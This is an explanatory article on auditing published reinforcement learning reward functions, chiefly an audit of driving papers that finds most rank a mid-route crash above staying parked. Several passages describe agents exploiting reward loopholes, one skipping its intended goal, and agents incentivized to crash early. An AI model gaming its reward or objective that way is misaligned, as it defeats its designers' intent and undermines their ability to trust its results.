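# Audits and sanity checks of published reinforcement learning reward functions

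## What a reward function ranks, and what it means to check one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task from experience. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm changes the agent's behavior to increase the total reward. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. For a game of Go, it gives 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Most practical tasks come without such a rule, so a researcher has to write one. The algorithm uses no other description of the task, so an error in the reward function changes the task the agent is trained to do. Since 2021, a few studies have audited published reward functions, mostly for self-driving cars, to see whether they score good behavior above bad.

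*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture by the computer scientist Brad Knox, compares two cars. The first sets off toward its destination and receives +1 for progress at each of four steps. Then it crashes and receives −1, for a total of +1 +1 +1 +1 −1 = +3. The second stays parked and receives 0 at every step, for a total of 0. The reward function ranks the drive that ends in a crash above staying parked, because the penalty for crashing is smaller than the reward the car has accumulated by the time it crashes.

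Each part of the example has a name. A state is the situation at one moment: where the car is, how fast it is moving, what stands around it. An action is what the agent does next, such as braking or steering. A policy, π, assigns a probability to each action in each state, and so describes the agent's whole way of behaving. One complete course of behavior, such as a single drive from start to end, is a trajectory, τ. The reward function R takes a state s, an action a and the state that follows, and produces a number. Adding up those numbers along a trajectory gives its return:

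G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The two returns in the example are +3 and 0. Traffic is unpredictable, and a policy may itself choose at random, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. Its score is therefore an average, the expected return:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

The average runs over the possible starting states, the policy's random choices and the ways the environment may respond. Nobody can observe J directly, but the mean return over many drives is an unbiased estimate of it. These definitions follow *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), the central audit of published reward functions, and leave out discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Other fields use different names for the same objects. Decision theorists speak of utility, and control engineers minimize a cost, which is a return with its sign reversed, so most checks on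 a reward function also work on a cost function.

### Every reward function is a ranking

The algorithm works with total reward, so a single reward reveals little. Of two trajectories that start in the same state, the one with the larger total, or return, ranks higher. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) extends this rule to lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, by ranking them on expected return. When researchers write that a reward function "prefers" one drive to another, they mean only this comparison of sums. The ranking covers every possible trajectory and every lottery over them, including those the designer never considered.

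An example in Knox's lecture and the paper by Muslimani and colleagues shows how the sizes of returns, and not just their order, can produce a ranking nobody intended. A successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Most people would rank the three in that order. A policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. This is more than 0, so the reward function ranks the policy above staying parked, although few passengers would. If a crash counted −500, the order of the three outcomes would stay the same, but the policy would rank below staying parked.

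| | Crash counts −50 | Crash counts −500 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful drive | 10 | 10 |
| Parked car | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | −50 | −500 |
| 90% successful drive, 10% crash | 4 | −41 |

Small edits to a reward function can reorder trajectories in ways that are easy to miss. Doubling every reward preserves the ranking because all returns double together, but adding a constant to every step can change it. Suppose the designer notices the problem with the +3 drive and raises the crash penalty to 5. The drive now totals −1, below the parked car's 0. The designer then subtracts 0.1 at every step to discourage dawdling. The crash ends the drive after five steps, for a total of −1.5, while a car that stays parked for a 100-step episode totals −10, so the crash ranks higher again. According to Knox, a constant shift leaves the best policies unchanged if all trajectories from a given state have the same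 length. Tasks that stop at a goal or a failure do not usually meet this condition.

The lecture also gives an example in which an agent moves through a grid and should reach a goal cell as quickly as possible. If the reward is -1 for every step until the agent arrives, the return is the negative of the travel time, so faster routes rank higher. Suppose the designer instead tries to give more helpful feedback with a reward function that gives 1 for each step toward the goal and 0 for any other step. The return now counts steps toward the goal, and an agent can take any number of those by stepping back and forth. From five cells away, walking straight to the goal earns 5. Stepping back and forth earns 6 within twelve moves, and the total keeps growing for as long as the agent stays away from the goal.

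A reward function is aligned if its ranking matches that of the people it should serve. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) defines an aligned reward function as one that adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. In his lecture, Knox also requires the rankings to match over lotteries, which is stricter, as the table shows. Muslimani and colleagues treat alignment as a matter of degree.

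A reward function can give the policy people want the highest expected return and still be misaligned, because its ranking of the other policies also matters. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Suppose a user ranks three states A > B > C and the reward function ranks them A > C > B. The agent goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. The +3 reward function has the same flaw. A car that reaches its destination would presumably earn more than 3, so a perfect optimizer would drive there, but if the road were closed, it would crash rather than stay parked. Muslimani and colleagues add that an agent that learns while in use spends much of its time following policies that are far from the best, so the order of the mediocre ones matters as well.

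The definition also assumes that people have a complete ranking for the reward function to match. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a ranking of lotteries can come from a reward function. Four of their five conditions are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person ranks one above the other or holds them equal.
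- Transitivity: the ranking contains no cycles.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together, the first four axioms guarantee a numerical utility whose expected value reproduces the ranking. A fifth axiom makes it possible to split the utility into rewards for single steps. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiply the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on that step.

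Some reasonable goals fail these conditions. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals, such as "go as fast as possible, provided that expected crashes stay below a limit", can violate independence and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that a reward function can encode only goals without incomparable values. If someone thinks that a pedestrian's safety and a passenger's time have no common measure, no reward function can fully match their preferences.

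An audit doesn't need a complete ranking of trajectories, only a pair that everyone ranks the same way. If everyone would rather have a parked car than a certain crash, and a reward function ranks the crash higher, the reward function is misaligned, whatever people think about other pairs. Ranking trajectories correctly doesn't prove that a reward function is aligned, however. A reward function can order the crash, the parked car and the successful drive correctly and still be wrong about the gamble between them, like the one with −50 in the table.

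### Checking the reward and judging the agent

A reinforcement learning project can go wrong in three separate ways. The reward function may rank behavior wrongly. The algorithm may fail to find a policy with a high expected return. And the agent may behave badly after training even though the reward function was right and the algorithm found such a policy.

Experiments have produced the last possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters placed the coin at random, the agent still ran to the end and often skipped the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correct, since the agent earned it if and only if it collected the coin. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had led to the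 same behavior, and the agent had learned to go to the end. An audit of the reward function would correctly have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in what the agent had learned. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found further examples in several other kinds of deep learning system.

Most researchers who want to judge a reward function train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and describe how it can mislead researchers. They may reject a good reward function because the algorithm failed to optimize it, or accept a bad one because the agent happened to do the right thing in the test environment, as with the three states A, B and C. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes the first problem in rewards learned from human data: when the agent fails, it is often unclear whether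 the reward or the optimization is to blame.

Suppose a car crashes after training. In the +3 example, the reward function gives the crash a higher return than staying parked, so the reward function is certainly at fault. The algorithm may also have optimized poorly, if a safe arrival would have earned more. With a crash penalty of 50, the same drive would total −46. An agent that still crashed would have earned less than the 0 it could have had by staying parked, which points to weak optimization. Telling these cases apart requires the returns, which published work often omits. Knox and colleagues found that only three of the eight driving papers they examined reported return. Most compared policies by other measures, so a reader who saw frequent collisions could not tell how far the reward function was responsible.

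A flaw in a reward function can also go unnoticed when the optimizer is weak. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports an experiment with nine deliberately flawed reward functions in four simulated environments. The experimenters trained agents of different capacities on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true reward. As model capacity grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and behavior changed abruptly in four. Someone who had tested only the smaller models in those cases could have approved a reward function that failed with a larger one.

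Training is also expensive. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) calls the rollout method potentially dangerous where safety is critical, partly because it cannot distinguish a faulty reward from faulty optimization. Muslimani and colleagues add that designers who keep adjusting a reward function in response to what they see may end up with one that suits only a single algorithm or test environment.

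Checking the reward function directly avoids these problems, because it takes only arithmetic. The auditor needs the formula, the length of a time step, the rules for when an episode ends, and a few trajectories to score. The auditor does not have to train an agent, and the result holds for any algorithm later applied to the task. The check does not predict what a particular agent will do. A poor optimizer may never find the crash that a reward function favors, and a good reward function does not rule out an agent like the one that ran past the coin. But better optimization cannot correct a wrong ranking, and it usually makes the consequences worse.

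Reward functions for driving are hard to write. A good drive depends on many outcomes, including progress, travel time, collisions, traffic violations, fuel use and passenger comfort. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators weigh these outcomes differently. Much of the feedback also comes only at the end of the trip, so designers are tempted to add rewards along the way for driving in a style they think is good.

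## How the survey of driving papers was done

The audit began as a literature survey. Brad Knox, Alessandro Allievi, Holger Banzhaf, Felix Schmitt and Peter Stone, of Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They included all 13 papers on the subject that they found in top-tier robotics and machine learning venues when they started. The other six come from respected venues more focused on autonomous driving, and the article gives no rule for choosing them. Three of the 19 date from 2017, five from 2018, nine from 2019 and two from 2020.

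The team then picked ten "focus papers" and tried to establish the complete task in each, usually by writing to the authors. They call the choice arbitrary. Eight of the ten come from the top-tier group, so less prominent venues have little weight. The team also read the other nine papers closely but did not chase every missing detail, because the patterns in the first ten were so consistent. Judgments that need only the reward terms can therefore cover all 19 papers, but those that need a return can cover only the ten focus papers, and in practice cover nine because a collision appears to be impossible in one of the tasks.

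This sample can show that a flaw was common in prominent driving research between 2017 and 2020, but not how common it is in later papers, in the systems that car companies use, or in other tasks. The same five people made all the judgments, and they call some of them subjective, such as whether a reward term measures an outcome or only hints at how to drive. They wrote that they "do not seek to condemn" the papers, which they consider excellent in many regards. A paper can introduce a useful simulator or learning method and still have a poor reward function.

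### The ten focus papers

Five of the ten papers use CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and Liang and colleagues (2018), Chen and colleagues (2019), Wang and colleagues (2020) and Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) also used it. These five papers share some of the simulator's conventions, so they are not fully independent cases. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections, including some where it could not see all the traffic. Jaritz and colleagues (2018) used a racing video game. Cai and colleagues (2019) studied driving through crowds, Min and colleagues (2019) studied highway driving, and Huegle and colleagues (2019) studied a task with lane changes.

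The table summarizes the audit's reconstruction. A discount factor of γ multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its full value. A dagger marks entries based at least partly on correspondence.

| Focus paper | Reward terms | Time step | γ | What ends an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy 2017 | Change in distance covered (m); 0.05 × change in speed (km/h); −0.00002 × change in collision damage; −2 × change in overlap with sidewalk; −2 × change in overlap with other lane | Not stated; 0.1 s inferred | Probably 0.99† | Collision, arrival, time limit |
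| Isele 2018 | −0.01 per step; −10 for a collision; +1 for arrival | 0.2 s | 0.99† | Collision, arrival, limit of 20 or 60 s |
| Jaritz 2018 | Speed along the road, reduced for a wrong heading and for distance from the middle (one of four versions) | 0.033 s† | 0.99† | Car stops progressing, leaves the road or goes the wrong way |
| Liang 2018 | Speed (km/h), within limits; penalty for steering against the command; −100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, −50 for other objects; −100 for overlap with sidewalk; −100 for overlap with opposite lane | 0.1 s | 0.9 | Collision, arrival, time limit |
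| Cai 2019 | −0.1 per step; −0.1 for any acceleration; −1000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v (m/s)† | 0.1 s | 1† | Collision, arrival†; runs stop at 120 s |
| Chen 2019 | The smaller of v and 10 − v (m/s); −0.5 × squared steering angle; −10 for a collision; −1 for leaving the lane†; −0.1 per step | 0.4 s, with rewards every 0.1 s | 0.99† | Collision, arrival, leaving the lane, 50 s† |
| Huegle 2019 | +1 per step; minus the relative deviation from the desired speed; −0.01 for a lane change | 2 s | 0.99† | Nothing† |
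| Min 2019 | (v − 40)/40, with v from 40 to 80 km/h; +0.5 for overtaking; −0.25 for a lane change; −10 for a collision | One simulator frame, length unknown† | 0.99 | Collision, end of track† |
| Toromanoff 2020 | Closeness to desired speed (0 to 1)†; penalties for distance from the planned path and for wrong heading†; −1 when the episode ends | 0.1 s | 0.99† | Collision, leaving the path, red light, standing still without cause† |
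| Wang 2020 | +100 for arrival; −50 for a collision or timeout; −10 for running a red light; −1 for the wrong lane; smaller terms for speed, distance traveled and gaps to other vehicles† | About 1 s | 0.99 | Collision, arrival, leaving the lane, red light, time limit |

The discount factor came from correspondence for seven of the ten papers, as did some or all of the rules for ending an episode for five and details of the reward formula for four. Three papers gave no usable time step. The papers' authors could not always supply the missing details. The CARLA paper's first author only suspected that the discount factor had been 0.99, and the first author on the paper by Min and colleagues did not know how many simulated seconds one frame lasted.

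### The eight checks

The team applied eight checks to these papers. Each describes a fault to look for:

1. **Unsafe reward shaping:** some terms reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no assurance that they leave the best policies unchanged.
2. **Mismatched preference orderings:** the reward function ranks two trajectories in the opposite order from people.
3. **Undesired risk tolerance:** the reward function favors a gamble that people would refuse.
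4. **Learnable loopholes:** trained agents behave badly in a way that raises their return.
5. **Missing attributes:** an outcome that people care about has no term.
6. **Redundant attributes:** two or more terms count the same outcome.
7. **Trial-and-error reward design:** the designer tuned the reward function by watching what agents learned from it.
8. **Incomplete description:** the paper omits part of the reward function, the discount factor, the termination conditions or the length of a time step.

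The checks need different kinds of evidence. Comparing preference orderings or risk tolerance requires arithmetic on a few trajectories. Identifying shaping and missing or redundant attributes requires reading the formula and judging what a good drive should achieve. A search for loopholes usually starts from the behavior of a trained agent. The team learned about trial-and-error design by asking the designers. The same fault can turn up under several checks. For example, a loophole also means that the reward function ranks a pair of trajectories in the wrong order.

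In the preprint, Knox and colleagues treat failures of the first four checks as defects in the reward function and failures of the last four only as warnings that call for a closer look. The journal version also counts missing attributes as a defect, making five defects and three warnings. It applies that check to the focus papers, which the preprint had not done, and finds that each of the ten lacks at least one attribute. Every focus paper therefore has a defect under the journal's classification, but this depends on the team's own list of what a driving reward should contain.

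### Descriptions with parts missing

The last check is whether the paper describes the reward function and its setup completely. An incomplete paper may still have a sound reward function, but nobody outside the project can confirm that it is sound. Of the ten focus papers, only the one by Liang and colleagues fully describes the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

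The reward function of Isele and colleagues shows why all four matter. It gives −0.01 at every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for arrival. The audit assumes that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, so a crash halfway comes after 2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds per step that is 10 steps, for a return of 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1. A parked car waits 100 steps for the 20-second limit and gets −1. Now suppose that the paper had left out one detail and a reader had guessed it wrongly:

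| The reader's assumption | Parked car | Crash halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as specified, without discounting | −1 | −10.1 |
| Penalty of 0.2 per step instead of 0.01 | −20 | −12 |
| 60 steps per second instead of 5 | −12 | −11.2 |
| Time limit of 300 seconds instead of 20 | −15 | −10.1 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | −0.1 | −3.9 |

Three of the four wrong guesses rank the crash above the parked car because they increase the penalty for waiting. No discount factor between 0 and 1 can reverse the order of this pair, but a factor of 0.9 reduces the difference between the two returns from 9.1 to 3.8.

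The size of a collision penalty therefore means little by itself. Isele et al., Chen et al. and Min et al. all set it at 10. In Isele et al.'s reward function, that equals the total penalty for 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds of delay. In Chen et al.'s, a car moving at a steady 5 meters per second earns 4.9 every tenth of a second, so it offsets the penalty in about a fifth of a second.

Termination rules can matter as much as the reward formula. Toromanoff and colleagues reward closeness to a desired speed, and a stationary car that should be doing 30 km/h still receives 0.25 at each step. The episode ends if the car stands still without cause. We assumed that this rule takes effect after 10 seconds, so the parked car receives a total of 25, compared with 599 for the drive that crashes halfway. A reader who did not know the rule might assume that the parked car keeps receiving 2.5 per second,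 in which case its total would pass that of the crashed drive after about four minutes.

Where correspondence left gaps, the team made assumptions and printed them with the calculations. They assumed a 1-kilometer route for several papers that gave no length. For Min and colleagues, they assumed 30 steps per second, a common default in Unity, the game engine the simulator used. At 80 km/h the car receives a reward of 1 per step, so driving half a kilometer yields 675 at 30 steps per second but only 225 at 10. The step rate matters less when comparing the drive with a parked car, which scores 0, because the drive's return stays positive after the crash penalty of 10 as long as a step lasts less than about two seconds.

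As a general rule, the team assumed that the successful part of a drive incurs no needless penalties and that any positive term takes its most favorable value. This also raises the return of the crash drive, whose first half goes well, and so makes it easier for the crash to score higher than the parked car. The rule is still reasonable for an audit, since a strong learning algorithm would optimize for the same favorable values. Knox and colleagues expect that other assumptions would not change their qualitative results and invite readers to try some.

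They also conjecture that papers which omit such details tend to have worse reward functions, perhaps because writing out a specification makes its author think about it. They did not test this, and the ten papers cannot settle it because only one, by Liang and colleagues, is complete. The little evidence there is points the other way. Liang and colleagues' reward function ranks the crash above the parked car, while the two that rank the pair correctly, one by Isele and colleagues and one by Cai and colleagues, come from papers that omit details. The arithmetic above is a stronger argument for complete reporting.

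### What reporting standards ask for

General standards for machine learning papers do not name these four items. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has a checklist for authors. *DyJR* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning method, includes the checklist with its answers. The reproducibility question asks whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. An author could reasonably take that to include the time step and the termination rules, but the question does not mention them. The guidelines suggest releasing code, which would usually show all four items even where the text omits them, but the conference does not require it.

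Reward Reports come closer to the subject. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed them as documentation for reinforcement learning systems, based on datasheets for data and "model cards" for trained models. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) gave them a template with six sections, from the system's purpose to its maintenance. Designers use it to explain how they engineered the reward function, including whether they scaled and combined several terms and how they chose the scaling. They also describe the planning horizon, the known failures and the environment used for evaluation. The template does not explicitly require the discount factor, the termination conditions or the time step, though a thorough answer could include them. Its main purpose is to let the public and regulators follow a deployed system as it changes, so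 it includes a changelog and questions about who can contest the system's decisions.

One of the worked examples in Gilbert and colleagues does supply all four items. It describes a hypothetical system that smooths traffic at a freeway exit in California. The reward is at most 25 per step, when traffic moves at the desired 25 meters per second and the controlled vehicles keep their distance. A step lasts 0.2 seconds, the discount factor is 0.999, and a collision ends the run. The example gives the length of a full one-hour run as 1,800 steps, but at 0.2 seconds per step it would be 18,000. The highest possible undiscounted return is 45,000 with the first figure and 450,000 with the second. The second figure is correct, because the example also equates about 700 steps with slightly over two minutes, which fits 0.2 seconds per step. An outsider can find and correct the mistake only because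 the example gives so much detail.

Castro (2025) later made the recommendation that most closely matches the audit's list. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, he urges researchers to state exactly how their software corresponds to the mathematical problem they claim to solve, including its states, actions, rewards and transitions. He separately asks them to report the discount factors used in training and in evaluation. This is advice from one researcher at Google DeepMind, not a condition of publication.

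Castro's examples come from Atari video games, a standard test for learning algorithms, where the same omissions cause problems. Some games give the player several lives, and an experimenter can choose to end the episode when the player loses one. Two popular software libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium, leave this option off by default, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 turn it on. In Castro's experiments, the setting had a large effect on measured performance. Most experiments also repeat each action for four frames, which changes the effective time step, and many limit every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent gets the same reward for gaining 1 point as for gaining 1,000. If a paper names only the game and the algorithm, readers can't tell which of these settings were used.

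## Testing whether a reward function prefers a crash to staying parked

After filling in the missing details, Knox and colleagues could work out what a whole drive earns under each reward function. This allowed them to carry out the second check on their list, the comparison of preference orderings. If people agree that trajectory A is worse than trajectory B, A must have the lower return:

A is worse than B ⇒ G(A) < G(B)

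The check is useful because people find it hard to give a drive a number but often easy to say which of two drives is better. In his lecture, Knox calls it the most powerful method he knows of for finding misalignment in a reward function. It takes four steps:

1. Choose two trajectories that nearly everyone ranks the same way. The audit uses a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway to the destination, and a car that never leaves its parking place.
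2. Fix the assumptions: the length of the route, the speed, the duration of a time step, what ends the episode, and what happens in the crash.
3. Compute both returns. Multiply the terms that apply at every step by the number of steps, then add the one-time terms, such as a collision penalty.
4. Compare the returns. If the crash scores at least as high as the parked car, the reward function fails.

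In the first step, the idle car should be in a parking place. Stopping in a highway lane is unsafe, so people might disagree about whether it is better than driving on. The drive in the audit's pair offers little benefit because it is certain to end in a crash before the passenger arrives. Knox and colleagues presume that any appropriate group of stakeholders would rather leave the car parked, except in unusual circumstances. For example, someone fleeing a wildfire might prefer to get halfway.

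A reward function that gives a crash a higher return than staying parked is flawed, but the size of the difference does not show how serious the flaw is, because scaling up every reward would enlarge the difference without changing the ranking. The seriousness depends on how strongly people prefer staying parked to crashing, and few people would find that choice close.

### The CARLA reward function

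Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained an agent to drive to a destination in a simulated town. At each step it received

r = 1000 Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

Here Δd is how many kilometers closer the car came to its goal during the step, so the first term gives 1 per meter. Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage. Δs and Δo are the changes in the fraction of the car that overlaps the sidewalk and the opposite lane.

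Every term measures a change, so the intermediate values cancel and the total reward for a drive depends only on the values at the start and end. A car moving at 60 km/h when the episode ends receives 0.05 × 60 = 3 for its speed, however often it slowed down.

Knox and colleagues assume a 1-kilometer route and a final speed of 60 km/h for both drives. They score the crash damage as 1, which they read as the maximum, and assume that the car is entirely in the opposite lane when it crashes.

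| Term | Crash halfway | Parked car | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed gained | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Collision damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap with sidewalk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap with opposite lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Return** | **501** | **0** | **1,003** |

The crash scores far higher than staying parked. Without the damage term, the crash drive totals 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, so a collision penalty would have to exceed 501 to make the total negative. The penalty in this calculation is 0.00002, about 25 million times too small.

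A penalty that small may mean the audit misread the formula. The audit's appendix describes collision damage as a number between 0 and 1, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues give that range only for the two overlap terms and give no range or unit for damage. Elsewhere they describe the simulator's collision reading as the "cumulative impact" of collisions, which sounds more like a physical force than a fraction. The small coefficient also makes more sense if the damage figure can be large.

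The simulator's later documentation supports this second reading. CARLA's *Measurements* defines collision intensity as accumulated impulse, the change in momentum caused by a collision, in kilogram-meters per second. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a wall at 60 km/h (16.7 meters per second) and stops, the impulse is about 25,000. Multiplying this by 0.00002 gives a penalty of 0.5, so the crash drive still totals about 500. A penalty of 501 would require the impulse of about a thousand such crashes.

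However, CARLA's *release 0.8.0* (2018) introduced these units only in March 2018, after the paper came out. The release notes do not give the older unit for collisions. Unreal Engine, the game engine underneath CARLA, normally measures length in centimeters. If the older collision reading also used centimeters, the same impact would count as 2.5 million and the penalty would be 50. The crash drive would then total about 451, still more than staying parked.

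In the CARLA paper, Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that their agent seldom hit pedestrians because of the "large negative reward" for doing so, but their formula has no separate term for pedestrians. If they used an unpublished penalty for hitting pedestrians, it could change how a drive that hits a pedestrian ranks against staying parked, but not how a drive that hits a car or a pole ranks.

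The other detail is that the training routine in the code CARLA released with the trained agent limits the reward at each step to between −1 and 1 by default. The release contains no complete training program, so it is unclear whether the original training run used this setting. If it did, the reward for a step with a collision could not fall below −1, however large the penalty in the formula. At 60 km/h the car covers 1.67 meters per step and would receive the maximum reward of 1 each time. Half the route takes 300 steps, so the crash drive would still total about 299.

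### Seven of nine prefer the crash

The next table gives the audit's returns for every focus paper it could score, with large values rounded to whole numbers. The last two columns give the paper's collision penalty and the penalty at which crashing and staying parked would have equal returns, with every other term unchanged. A reward function passes only if its collision penalty is above that level.

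| Focus paper | Crash halfway | Parked car | Successful drive | Collision penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | 0.00002 | 501 |
| Jaritz 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | None | 532,980 |
| Liang 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | 100 | 17,000 |
| Chen 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | 10 | 661.5 |
| Min 2019 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 | 10 | 684 |
| Toromanoff 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | 1 | 575 |
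| Wang 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 | 50 | 3,936 |
| Isele 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Cai 2019 | −516 | −120 | −31 | 500 | 104 |

Seven of the nine reward functions rank the crash above the parked car. The two that rank the pair correctly are from Isele et al. and Cai et al. Knox et al. reported the same count in their 2021 preprint. They did not calculate returns for the nine survey papers outside the focus group, but after reading those papers' reward functions, they expected a similar proportion to fail.

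Most of the seven fail by a wide margin. To pass, Chen and colleagues would have to raise their collision penalty from 10 to more than 661, and Liang and colleagues would have to raise theirs from 100 to more than 17,000. Liang and colleagues would need such a large penalty because their reward function adds the car's speed in km/h to the reward ten times a second, so a car driving at 60 km/h receives 600 per second.

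Two of the printed returns do not follow from the audit's own formulas. In Cai and colleagues' reward function, the collision penalty is 1000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed at impact in meters per second. The audit assumes 40 meters in 29.6 seconds, or about 1.35 meters per second, which gives a penalty of 2,326 and a total of −2,342. The audit printed −516, which is the total for an impact speed of zero. In Min and colleagues' reward function, the successful drive should score 10 points more than printed, apparently because the audit subtracted a collision penalty even though the drive had no collision. Neither correction changes the ranking of the three trajectories.

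The audit could not score the tenth focus paper, by Huegle and colleagues, because a collision appears to be impossible in its task. The reward function has no collision term. The task also has no end, so there is no destination and no halfway point at which to place a crash.

The paper by Jaritz and colleagues is also a special case. It presents the task as a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by real-world safety standards. Its reward function rewards speed along the road and has no penalty for collisions. In a video game race, a driver who crashes after half a lap has arguably done no worse than one who never left the starting line, and no one gets hurt. The test depends on people agreeing that a crash is worse than staying parked, and here they may not. Without this paper, six out of eight reward functions fail the test.

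### Why the penalties are too small

Most of these reward functions pay the car at every step and charge it for a crash only once. If a car earns r per step, drives for n steps and then pays a penalty P, its return is

G(crash) = n × r − P

The reward for driving grows with the length of the drive while the collision penalty stays fixed, so a long enough drive will outweigh any penalty. Suppose the CARLA reward function had a collision penalty of 510. On a 1-kilometer route, the crash would total −9 and rank below staying parked. On a 2-kilometer route, the car would cover a kilometer before crashing and total 491, so the crash would again rank above staying parked.

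This mistake is easy to make because a designer sees the penalty next to the reward for a single frame, which makes the penalty look large. In the reward function by Min and colleagues, the car can earn back a penalty of 10 in ten simulator frames at the maximum speed reward of 1 per frame.

A penalty for waiting can also make a crash score higher than staying parked. Chen and colleagues subtract 0.1 every tenth of a second, so a car that sits still until the 50-second limit totals −50. A car that crashes at once and leaves its lane loses 10 + 1 points, for a total of −11. It ranks above the parked car without having driven any distance. According to its documentation, highway-env, a collection of simulated driving tasks, forbids negative rewards because an agent that expects to keep losing points may prefer to end the episode early by causing a collision.

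Forbidding negative rewards removes the incentive to crash early, but the reward function can still rank a crash above staying parked. A car that crashes keeps everything it earned before the crash, while a parked car may earn nothing.

Another remedy is to cap the total reward for progress. Knox and colleagues discuss measuring progress as a share of the whole route, so that a complete drive scores 1 whether it covers 1 kilometer or 100. If the other terms never increase the return, a collision penalty above 1 gives every crash a lower return than a parked car that scores 0.

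Some recent work also rewards the share of the route completed. *CaRL* (2025) makes this the only source of reward in a system for training driving planners. It ends the episode after a collision or another major infraction, and it reduces the reward while the car breaks lesser rules, such as the speed limit. When the episode ends early, the car loses the reward it could still have earned but keeps the reward for the distance already covered, so a design of this kind passes the parked-car test only if it also subtracts enough at the crash.

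### How much depends on the assumptions

The audit's results depend on assumed route lengths, speeds and other details, and different assumptions could in principle reverse a result. Route length matters little, however. The audit's calculation used a 1-kilometer route, while average routes in the CARLA paper ranged from 100 to 770 meters. On a 100-meter route, the drive with the crash would still earn a total reward of 51, compared with 0 for staying parked.

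Under the audit's remaining assumptions, all seven reward functions give the crash a higher total reward than staying parked once the car has driven about 31 meters. The reward function by Liang and colleagues requires the longest distance because it gives 36 per meter and subtracts 1,100 in the crash, including 1,000 for a second spent in the opposite lane. The distance is about 22 meters for the reward function by Toromanoff and colleagues and 7 meters for the one by Min and colleagues.

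A constant speed is also less of a restriction than it seems. Liang et al. and Jaritz et al. reward speed at every step, and speed added up over time is distance. A slower car earns less per step but takes more steps to cover the same ground, so its total for half the route is the same, as long as it stays within the reward function's speed limits.

The return of the parked car is more open to dispute. For most papers, the car is assumed to sit still in the simulator until the time limit or another rule ends the episode. The highway task in Min and colleagues' paper allows no speed below 40 km/h, so the parked car is treated as never having been sent out and scores 0. If every parked car scored 0, the crash would still have the higher return in seven cases, because those seven crash drives have positive returns and the other two have negative ones.

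Time limits matter more for the two reward functions that pass, because they pass only if the total penalty for staying parked is limited. Knox and colleagues suspect that most such limits exist to keep training manageable and are not part of the task. Under the reward function by Cai and colleagues, a parked car loses 1 point per second, and the audit stops the count after 120 seconds. With no limit, the parked car's return would fall below the printed return of the crash after about nine minutes, or below the corrected one after 39 minutes. Under the reward function by Isele and colleagues, the parked car's return would fall below that of the crash in less than three and a half minutes.

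The result for Wang and colleagues depends most heavily on an assumption. Their parked car scores −3,711 mainly because it loses points for not moving at its desired speed, which the audit fixes at 60 km/h. In the actual task, the agent sets the desired speed itself by choosing to speed up or slow down. If it cut the desired speed to almost zero at the start and then waited, it would lose almost nothing on this term. It would still collect points for keeping its distance from other vehicles:

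| | Desired speed 60 km/h | Desired speed near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the desired speed | −6,001 | 0 |
| Covering no distance | −360 | −360 |
| Distance from other vehicles | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Running out of time | −50 | −50 |
| **Return of the parked car** | **−3,711** | **2,290** |

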